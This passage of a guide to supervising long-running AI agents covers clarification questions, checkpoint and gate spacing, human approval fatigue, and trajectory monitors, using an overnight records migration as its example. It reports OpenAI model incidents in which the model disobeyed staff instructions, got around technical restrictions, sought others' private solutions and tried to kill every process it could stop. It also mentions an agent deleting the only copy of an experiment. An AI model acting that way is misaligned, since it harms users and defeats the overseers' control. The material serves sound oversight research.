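The rule is only as good as the agent's estimates. Pu and colleagues had a language model score each piece of information in a task for how badly the task would fail without it and how easily an agent could guess it. They ranked the pieces by

criticality × (1 − guessability),

which has the same form as C × p. In another approach, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, and ask if the rating reaches a threshold. The instructions tell it to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind.

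Agents may give too little weight to the harm a mistake could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 69 families of system administration tasks whose instructions had varying gaps. When the target of an action was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one, and cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on their behaviour. A manager who knows a decision is hard to reverse should therefore say so, and preferably tell the agent to ask before making it.

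### Whether agents notice missing information

Anthropic's usage data show that Claude stops to ask questions, but they don't show whether it asks about the right things. Researchers test this by removing information from tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) started with 500 real software problems whose descriptions human reviewers had judged sufficient. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each description that left out details. Agents received the full description, the short one, or the short one with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full text.

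When the instructions required them to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more of the shortened problems than they did without asking, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Asking didn't save work, however. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without.

In a second experiment, agents received either version at random and could decide for themselves whether to ask. A neutral instruction said they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table gives the share of full descriptions on which agents asked needlessly and the share of shortened ones on which they failed to ask:

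| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at both. The strong instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek ask less. So a manager can't assume that telling an agent to ask when in doubt will have the intended effect.

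The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code longer before asking would count as missing the gap. The simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one, and these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Somewhat newer models differ just as much in how often they ask. Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete and found that GPT-5.2 asked too often and Gemini models too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task in one tool-use set at least once in three attempts. It solved 39% when two pieces of information were missing, and 81% when it also had a tool for asking a simulated user. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about a vague phrase like "the file", but were more likely to notice a gap if the researchers deleted the phrase altogether.

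Agents also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run and Claude 50%. In the 20-hour migration, the halfway point would be 4 a.m. on Saturday.

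### A separate agent that looks for gaps

One remedy is to have a second agent watch the run for missing information while the first writes the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* on a version of the same 500 software problems with information removed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

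*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post, gives further figures from a revised version of the paper. Claude solved 54.8% of the problems without asking questions and 70.4% with full instructions, so the pair recovered almost all of the difference. The pair asked questions on 69% of the problems, about three per problem. On the problems where it asked nothing, it solved 76.9%, while an agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%. If both figures cover the same problems, as they seem to, questions on them would have been unnecessary. On that assumption, asking raised success from about 44% to 66% on the problems where the pair did ask.

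Another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% with this arrangement, but it asked on 87% of the problems and averaged 8.7 questions. The person answering them would have much more work for the same result.

### Requirements that users leave unsaid

Users also leave out preferences they take for granted. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents discover these preferences over a long series of tasks. It simulates five users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, with 20 connected tasks each. Every task begins with a short request and has several hidden requirements, such as a file format the user chose in an earlier session.

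The agent could meet a hidden requirement unprompted or ask about it. If it did neither, the simulated user eventually supplied the information. Zhang and colleagues measured proactivity, the share of hidden requirements that the agent met or asked about, and completeness, the share of items on a checklist that the work satisfied. Four of the nine models show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
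|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Kimi's work was almost as complete as GPT-5.4's, but its users had to supply 57% of the hidden requirements, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4. Nobody would supply them during an overnight run, so Kimi's work would probably be less complete.

Earlier sessions helped agents work out what users wanted. When the researchers removed related earlier tasks, proactivity on the final task fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points across three models, while completeness fell by 2.5 points. A company that keeps its answers from one migration may need to answer fewer questions during the next.

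The proactivity score doesn't show how many questions were unnecessary, because it counts only hidden requirements and doesn't penalize extra questions. GPT-5.4 also simulated the users and graded part of the work, although experts disagreed with fewer than 4% of the judgements they checked.

### When people can't answer yet

One objection to asking in advance is that users often don't know what they want until they see a result. The manager may never have thought about self-employed customers, and if asked at six on Friday, she might answer hastily so she can go home.

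The rule above assumes that her answer is right. If it has a chance a of being wrong, asking pays only when

(p − a) × C > Q.

If she would be wrong 25% of the time and the agent 30%, asking her about a decision that would take ten hours to correct saves half an hour on average. That still justifies taking six minutes of her time on Friday evening, but not waking her at three in the morning.

The agent can get a better answer from the manager by showing her a result early. It could print two test invoices for one self-employed customer, one as a private customer and one as a business, and she might recognise the right one immediately. A sample of ten merged records could also help her choose the rule about duplicates. But if she can judge the layout of the new customer page only after staff have used it for a week, the agent should choose a layout, record the choice and keep it easy to change.

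### Choices that nobody foresees

A more serious objection is that agents may not foresee the most important choices. According to the same blog post, the pair of agents with Claude in Edwards and Schuster's test asked 58% of its questions after the early part of the run. Some of the gaps it asked about may have been visible from the start, but others probably appeared only as the work progressed.

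People also miss gaps in instructions they write themselves. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 programming tasks whose authors had written the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. The instructions for 29 of the tasks left at least one requirement ambiguous. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the instructions could coherently be read in two ways, and the reference solution followed one of them.

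Noticing what a task description leaves out is harder for a model than asking a good question about it, even when the model can see the finished work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed about five requirements from each of 100 task descriptions and gave models the completed code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.46 out of 1 for identifying what the description no longer specified, but 0.92 for the quality of its questions about the gaps it did find.

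An agent also won't ask about an assumption that it mistakes for a fact. If it is sure that the old system writes the day before the month, it will estimate p as zero and, under the rule, never ask. At each subgoal, the agent could list what it takes for granted, including things it is sure of, and give the source for each. The manager might then notice "dates are day-first" with no source beside it. None of these studies tested such a list.

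A rehearsal can reveal other gaps. If the agent runs 50 copied records through every subgoal on a test system on Friday afternoon, it will encounter the missing field while the manager is still at work. For choices that still come up at night, she can give a general instruction, such as to pick the option that is easiest to undo and record the choice.

### What a usable question contains

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares how three models responded to a request to "organize" a list. The first asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. The second began by asking about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. The third sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking.

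In the software tests, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions and Qwen 3 Coder six, but both got nearly the same amount of information. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a user might not know. The answers also have to change what the agent does, but Qwen sometimes asked where the faulty files were and then searched for them anyway.

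For the 400 customers, a question that the manager could answer from her phone might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Are self-employed customers private or business? |
| Why it matters | It changes the invoices of 400 customers |
| Already checked | The old system's manual and last year's invoices don't settle it |
| Options | All private, all business, or business only for those with a tax number |
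| Recommendation | Business only for those with a tax number |
| Needed by | 8 a.m. Saturday, before billing moves |
| If there is no answer | Mark all as private, record it and hold the billing switch |

The last row lets the agent continue working if she doesn't reply. But it should never treat her silence as permission for a step it can't undo. If it has asked whether to send the password email and she hasn't answered, it has to wait.

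## Where to place checkpoints

To wait for the manager's answer, the agent needs a fixed point in the plan where it stops. This is one of three kinds of checkpoint, which deal with different failures:

| Checkpoint | What happens there | Failures it deals with | Failures it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore point | The harness saves the state of the work | Crashes, and errors that something else detects | Errors nobody has noticed, which it saves with everything else |
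| Verification gate | A program or model tests the work, and the agent continues only if it passes | Wrong results that the test covers | Errors outside the test, and mistakes in the requirements |
| Approval point | A person decides whether the agent may continue | Steps that follow the instructions but are unwanted | Errors that the person doesn't see or recognise |

Suppose the agent swaps the day and month in some birth dates. A restore point would save the wrong dates without detecting the error. A gate that compares a sample with customers' original documents can catch it. The manager probably won't catch it at an approval point if she sees only a message that the agent has converted 12,000 dates. But an approval point would let her delay the password email if she knows that the company is changing its name on Monday. No test would reveal the need to wait, because the email does exactly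 what the instructions ask.

Gates and restore points also depend on each other. An agent that finds an error at a gate needs a restore point to return to, and without a gate it doesn't know whether the version saved there is correct.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds two conditions. A gate must be able to change what the agent does next, since the agent can carry on after an advisory reviewer records a rejection. The saved copies must also be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the backups, and points out that a warning in the agent's instructions wouldn't have changed that.

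### How far apart to place them

Each checkpoint takes time, but with too few the agent loses a lot of work whenever something goes wrong. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out the interval that best balances the two for computer jobs that fail at random. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a simple derivation.

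Suppose a program saves its state after every W hours of work, each save takes C hours, and failures occur every M hours on average. Saving adds about C/W to the running time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so the program has to repeat W/2 hours of work every M hours. The total loss, as a fraction of the working time, is about

C/W + W/(2M).

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives Young's rule:

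W = √(2CM).

Young applied his formula for the best time between checkpoints to an IBM computer with about 14.7 hours between failures. Each save took 15 seconds, so the best interval was about 21 minutes.

Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens, as they would notice a crash. Silent errors stay hidden until a test reveals them. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues therefore add a test before each save, at a cost of V. The test finds the error only at the end of the interval, so the program has to repeat the whole interval instead of half of it. The loss is now (C + V)/W + W/M, and the best interval is

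W = √((C + V)M).

The records agent makes a mistake on 1% of its six-minute steps, so M is 100 steps, or 10 hours. If saving and testing together take 5 minutes, the best interval is √(5 × 600), or about 55 minutes. With the same figures, Young's rule gives 77 minutes.

The exact interval matters less than avoiding extremes. If the tests are perfect and each repeat is a fresh chance, the migration takes this long on average:

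| Steps between gates | Work between gates | Length of the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 37.0 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour | 24.0 hours |
| 20 | 2 hours | 25.5 hours |
| 50 | 5 hours | 33.6 hours |
| 100 | 10 hours | 55.1 hours |
| 200 | 20 hours | 149.9 hours |

A gate after each two-hour subgoal adds only an hour and a half compared with hourly gates. The end of a subgoal also provides a definite result to test, unlike a point in the middle of a merge. The manager can therefore put the gates between subgoals and ignore the exact optimal spacing.

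She doesn't need to know M precisely either. If the agent made mistakes twice as often as she thought, the best interval would fall from 55 minutes to 39.

Both rules assume that failures arrive independently at a constant rate. Young remarked that real failures often come in bunches, because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues add that if the failure rate falls during a job, the intervals between checkpoints should get longer. Since researchers haven't established whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a run, roughly even spacing is a sensible starting point.

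### Silent errors and imperfect tests

Most of an agent's errors are probably silent, because the agent can usually continue after making one. An agent that has converted dates wrongly, for example, goes on to the next subgoal and reports success. In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared well after the decisive error. Finished work may also be wrong. In the 1,750 runs by four models that Jarmak reports, one model always submitted work but solved the task only 44% of the time.

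A gate therefore has to check evidence beyond the agent's own report. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates desktop programs and uses such gates. A planner chooses a subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier checks for evidence such as files, web addresses or command output. Only the verifier can mark the subgoal complete. In one run, the actor seemed to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file and kept the subgoal open until the image was on the disk.

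The researchers compared the verifier's final verdicts on 354 runs with those of the benchmark's own checker. The verifier accepted 81% of the runs that had succeeded, while a verifier that relied only on screenshots accepted 67%. But its scores imply that more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. Among 83 failed runs the researchers examined, the most common type of failure was misjudging the state of the work. The system sometimes accepted weak evidence or missed cases where a later action had undone an earlier result.

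If a gate misses an error, the harness saves the error in the next restore point. When a later gate rejects the work, the agent returns to a state that still contains the error. The harness should therefore keep several older restore points as well as the latest.

According to Bautista-Gomez and colleagues, evenly spaced gates are no longer optimal when tests are imperfect, and finding the best combination of tests is computationally very hard. Choosing the tests that offer the most accuracy for the time they take works well in practice. Quick tests can also run more often than saves. With perfect tests, for example, two extra tests between saves are worthwhile if each takes no more than a third as long as a save. In the migration, the harness could count the records after every batch and leave the slower comparison with the original documents until the end of the subgoal.

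### Before a step the agent can't undo

The spacing rules assume that the agent can repeat any work it loses, but it can't recall a password email it has already sent. If the gates came every 55 minutes, one might fall half an hour after the agent started writing to customers, and it could stop only the remaining emails. The agent needs a gate immediately before the first email, even if it passed another one ten minutes earlier.

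The first seven subgoals need no approval because the agent can redo them. For the last three, with billing now moving before the website, the manager could choose these checkpoints:

| Time on Saturday | Next step | Restore point | Gate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | Switch billing over | Copies of both databases | Test orders produce correct invoices | The manager approves both switches |
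| 11 a.m. | Switch the website over | Copies of both databases and the website's settings | Each new order has led to one invoice | None if the gate passes |
| 1 p.m. | Send the password emails | The text and the list of recipients | The link in a test email works | The manager opens the test email |

The agent reaches the billing switch at eight and waits an hour for the manager to read her messages. She approves the billing and website switches together to avoid a second interruption at eleven, but the agent can move the website only if billing works.

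### What restoring can't undo

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent and its data to an earlier state, but it doesn't undo emails already sent to customers or payments already made by banks. Few of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs touched outside systems, yet restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95.

A restore can also destroy good work. If the agent switches the website to the new database at eleven and that afternoon restores the database from a nine o'clock copy, it deletes every order customers have placed since the switch. Once other people are using a system, the agent may need to correct individual records instead.

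The restored agent may also repeat actions it has already taken. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The harness restores it to a point before the transfer, so it has no record of the payment and pays again. The bank treats this as a second payment because the language model writes a new request with a new reference number. A conventional program would normally reuse the original number, which would let the bank recognise the duplicate.

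The researchers tested this with simulated services and an agent running Qwen3-32B in Claude Code. The agent repeated the transaction in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers had put the restore point just before the irreversible action, so the results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use. But the migration's restore points are also just before irreversible actions, so the migration needs protection against repeating them.

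If the manager's approval is a single-use code, an agent restored to the moment before it used the code also has that code again. A simulated service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it a second time in both trials, while one that kept a record of used codes rejected it.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, including repeated emails and charges. They propose recording every irreversible action outside the state that the harness restores. A language model would compare each new request with this record. If the agent was repeating an action, the harness would return the earlier response without acting again. If the request differed in substance, the harness would block it until somebody explicitly started a separate branch of the run. The researchers haven't tested this remedy, and the language model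 could make mistakes when comparing requests. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which measures five frameworks against a formal specification for resuming work, includes a similar repair.

Jarmak recommends that the harness give each outside action an identifier and record it before the agent acts. After a crash, the agent retries with the same identifier. This works only if the outside service recognises the identifier or can report what has already happened.

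The contingency branch for the password emails already relies on a list of customers the agent has emailed. The harness should add each name just before sending the email, and keep the list when it restores everything else. If the run crashed between adding a name and sending the email, that customer might be on the list without having received it, and somebody would have to check with the mail provider.

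### How well people review plans

At an approval point, a person has to spot the flaws in a proposal that usually looks reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair or setting an alarm. Its original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

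The researchers compared four arrangements, in which participants could edit the plan, review each action as the agent carried it out, both, or neither. Those who reviewed actions could approve each one, give feedback or specify a different action. The researchers also asked everyone whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce a correct result.

Participants helped repair flawed plans and wrong actions, which improved the results, but being involved didn't make them better at knowing when to trust the agent. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Reviewing also took a lot of mental effort and made participants less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

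The participants had no money of their own at stake, and the model is old. Some of the plan scores also reflect the software's format, which allowed only one action in each main step, so a plan with two actions in one step would get a low score even if it made sense. The manager knows her company's work better than these participants knew their tasks, but she has to review a longer plan.

A reviewer could easily approve a plan that moves the website before billing, because each step looks reasonable by itself. A specific question would help her more than a general request for approval. If the agent had to explain how new orders would reach billing between the two moves, she could more easily see that the connection is missing.

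### How well people review individual actions

Reviewing every action doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands provides more direct evidence. Hyrax, a developer website, reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

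Hyrax plausibly attributes the decline to approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands at the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected any to be dangerous. Asking for fewer approvals would therefore have limited benefit unless people also had better information for each decision.

Users reject 39% of plans, and Hyrax infers from this that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. The difference suggests that people engage more with plans. However, a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and He and colleagues found that people can work on a plan and still misjudge it.

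In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, an automatic alternative, the default for several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands and would have let the other 116 through. Its success rate didn't fall during long sessions. A fair comparison with the testers also has to count the harmless actions each blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

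Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if it misinterpreted the user's intent or had too little information about the environment. It recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The welcome emails are an example of missing information about the environment, since a command to add a customer doesn't indicate that the new system will then email that customer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one form of isolation, a sandbox that keeps tools away from anything they could damage, as safe but laborious because people have to configure it for each new capability.

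When a decision is important, the manager can make her approval more useful by asking for better evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the password email contains a faulty link, and that sending it to everyone would create 20 hours of work for her. If reading a description lets her notice the fault 17% of the time, the approval saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.17 × 20 = 0.17 hours, or about ten minutes. If opening a test email lets her notice it 90% of the time, the approval saves an average of 54 minutes.

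In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial process control, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work but leaves people to deal with unusual situations. Over time, people lose skills they rarely practise, and they can't intervene well unless they know what the system has been doing. They are also poor at paying attention for long periods when almost nothing happens. A very reliable system can therefore leave its operator badly prepared for its rare failures.

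After several successful migrations, the manager may no longer remember how the old system handles duplicate customers, which she needs to know to approve an unusual merge. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The manager could likewise merge a few customers herself before each migration. The figures from Claude Code fit Bainbridge's concern about attention, but they don't show whether users are losing their skills.

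### When a person should take back control

The manager could also take over the work for a while, rather than only deciding whether to allow the next action. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. The AI either works alone or helps a person who directs the work and decides how much of it to check. The person makes fewer mistakes but costs more, and each switch between the two modes also has a cost.

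The main assumption is that errors cluster. Each error temporarily raises the chance of further errors, and the effect fades. In a simple version, the error rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + a × (the sum of e^(−b(t − s)) over all earlier errors),

where μ is the usual rate, s is the time of an earlier error, a is how much each error raises the rate, and b is how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose the records agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour. Each error raises the rate by 0.3, and this increase halves every hour. Immediately after an error, the rate is 0.4 an hour. Under the spacing rule for silent errors, the next gate would then come after about 27 minutes instead of 55. Three hours later, without another error, the interval would be back up to about 47 minutes. So after finding an error, the manager should check more often for a while, or take over if the errors keep coming.

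Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier errors help to predict later ones. They used 163 recorded sessions of coding agents from five software projects, and held out 78 sessions with 52 errors for testing. Models that included the history of errors predicted when errors would occur better than otherwise similar models without it. The improvement was equivalent to assigning each error about 20% higher likelihood, with a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 40%. History also improved predictions on a benchmark of 950 runs with 270 failures.

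The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels in the coding sessions are provisional. The results don't show that one error causes another, because some sessions may involve harder work. An error is a warning of more errors in either case, but correcting it prevents later ones only if it would have helped cause them.

The data don't test the rest of the model, including its assumption that checking stops errors from spreading. Yan and colleagues studied the decision to take over only in a simulation that built in this assumption. There, a policy that switched control between the person and the AI scored better than leaving either in control throughout. How long the person stayed in control depended heavily on the assumed numbers. In runs that started with the AI in control, the person's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 74% when the tendency of errors to cause others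 increased from 0.5 to 1.5 times its standard value. It fell from 76% to 14% when the fixed cost of human work increased from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value.

Nobody has measured these numbers for a job like the records migration, so the manager can't use the model to decide when to take over. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly. A silent error at two in the morning would raise the risk of further errors, but she wouldn't know about it until a gate detected it.

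## Monitoring a run while it is under way

The gates in the records migration are two hours apart, so an error the agent makes just after one gate can spread through twenty steps before the next. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or a language model, can catch such an error sooner by reading the run as it happens. It flags or stops the run without doing any of the work.

### What a monitor reads and what it can do

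Suppose the agent rehearses the migration on Friday with copies of 50 customer records and saves them in the project folder. Six hours later, the website's test service needs a settings file from the same folder, so the agent opens the folder to anyone with the link. The agent is allowed to save the records there, and it is allowed to share the folder because the settings aren't secret. Together, however, these steps let outsiders with the link read the customers' names, addresses and birth dates.

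Whether a monitor catches this depends on what it reads:

| The monitor reads | What it would notice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | The agent is sharing a folder so that a test can run | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| The whole trajectory | The shared folder contains the records from the rehearsal | Effects that the harness doesn't log, such as the welcome emails |
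| The actual state of the systems | Customer data is in a folder open to outsiders | Harm in systems that it doesn't check |

Monitors also differ in what they can do. One that only writes a log helps the manager find the shared folder on Monday. One that sends an alert helps her sooner, if she reads it. One that can pause the run prevents further harm until she decides what to do, but a false alarm at midnight would hold up the migration until she reads her messages at nine. One that can block a single action lets the agent continue with other work, but it has to assess the action before the agent takes it.

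The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions, but a monitor of this kind without access to the earlier steps would probably let the agent share the folder. A monitor of the file server could find the exposed data without that access, but usually only after the folder was open. It could then close the folder, but it couldn't retrieve copies that someone had already downloaded.

### OpenAI's long-running model

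OpenAI added a monitor that checks whole trajectories after problems with one of its models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The model behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed while OpenAI was using it internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring.

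In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. In another case, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. Both times, the model got around technical restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

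OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. An alert sent just after the post appeared would therefore have come too late.

OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. Its new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents and made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

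OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which was part of the problem. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. A monitor may also help, because the harness can give the monitor the manager's original instructions at every check, even if the agent read them long ago.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before publication.

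This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts or false-alarm rate, although it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The sessions contained failures the company already knew about, so the test shows little about new ones. A replayed run also doesn't always take the same course, because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly. If the model behaved well the second time, the monitor may have had nothing to catch.

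The severity ratings are also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command failed only because it timed out.

### Decisions that a user would want to check

OpenAI's monitor looks for actions that exceed an agent's limits. An agent can also make choices that break no rule but that the user would want to check, such as treating two customers with the same name and address as one person. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a set of software-engineering tests, to measure how well monitors find such choices.

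They call a decision consequential if it affects the task's goals, its constraints or how people should interpret the result. A consequential decision may still be reasonable. They consider it essential to disclose a decision that violates an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework or would probably change what the user chooses.

AgentMonBench has three subsets with 100 examples each. SpecGAP is the test with deleted requirements described earlier. In SilentSwap, the researchers changed five behaviours of a program so that it no longer matched its documentation, although it still passed all its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to just before the objection and has to name the decision the user should have had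 a chance to check. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

The researchers tested eight models on the raw material and on an organised version. To organise a session, a program groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, then sorts these groups by task. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for five of the models:

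| Monitor | Missing requirements: raw | Organised | Changed code: raw | Organised | User's objection: raw | Organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.505 | 0.464 | 0.671 | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.681 | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.560 | 0.708 | 0.443 | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
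| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.123 | 0.218 | 0.288 | 0.408 | 0.258 | 0.280 |

Organising the evidence helped most with locating changed code and less with recognising which decision mattered to the user, where no model scored above 0.52.

Decisive evidence was harder to find in longer records. In FeedbackTrace, three models working from raw sessions found at least one piece of it in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. Giving the models organised evidence raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Those sessions had a median length of about 86,000 tokens, and a 20-hour migration would probably produce a much longer record.

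The main difficulty, however, was using the evidence rather than finding it. Given organised evidence, the same three models still failed to describe the decision fully in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, by one judge's scoring. That evidence included the decisive events every time, so a longer context or a better search wouldn't have prevented these failures. Agents in failed runs, similarly, often have evidence of their errors and don't use it.

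The monitors' job was also easier in the main test because they were told that every session contained a decision worth checking. In a separate test, only half of the sessions contained one. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a check and 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16% of the sessions that didn't need a check, but it missed 46% of those that did.

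The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or set to low, so more reasoning might improve these results. Language models graded the descriptions of the decisions, and the two graders' scores differed by about 0.1 on average.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as a required review of the agent's own work. They ran each of five research tasks once with the review and once without. In one task, the agent without the review reported that extra training data had improved a classifier by 3.3 percentage points. With the review, it discovered that some of this data came from the records used to score the classifier, and it kept the original version. The review led the agent to disclose the main problem in all five tasks, but one pair of runs per task is too few to separate the review's effect from chance.

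### Finding where a run went wrong

An alert is more useful if it tells the manager where to look. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. People marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six large models then tried to find it.

The best model identified the exact step in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed computer-use runs. Allowing an error of three steps raised the best results to 49% and 54%. On scientific tasks, the best model found the exact step in 63% of failed runs, but those runs averaged only ten steps.

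It was easier to tell whether a run contained a mistake at all, but the models made different kinds of errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of those with a mistake, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed 68% of those with a mistake. All six models could read the complete run, whereas a live monitor can read only what has happened so far.

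The last step of a run often doesn't reveal that the run has failed. It looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs. A run can also complete its task and still cause harm. In one such run, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Language models audited the researchers' full collection of 2,518 runs and flagged 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters of these actions were irreversible, and a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of them.

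Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on the labelled runs. They report that it locates the first mistake in a run better than the much larger models. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%. The manager can't use it that way, because she can't move live customers several times and keep the best attempt. The researchers suggest that such a model could also catch errors during a run, but they report no test of this. Their paper is a draft with placeholders for some results.

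### Monitors that fail together

Six monitors that each miss most first mistakes could still be useful together if they missed different ones. For example, if three monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of harmful actions get past all three. The combined miss rate stays at 20% if they always miss the same actions.

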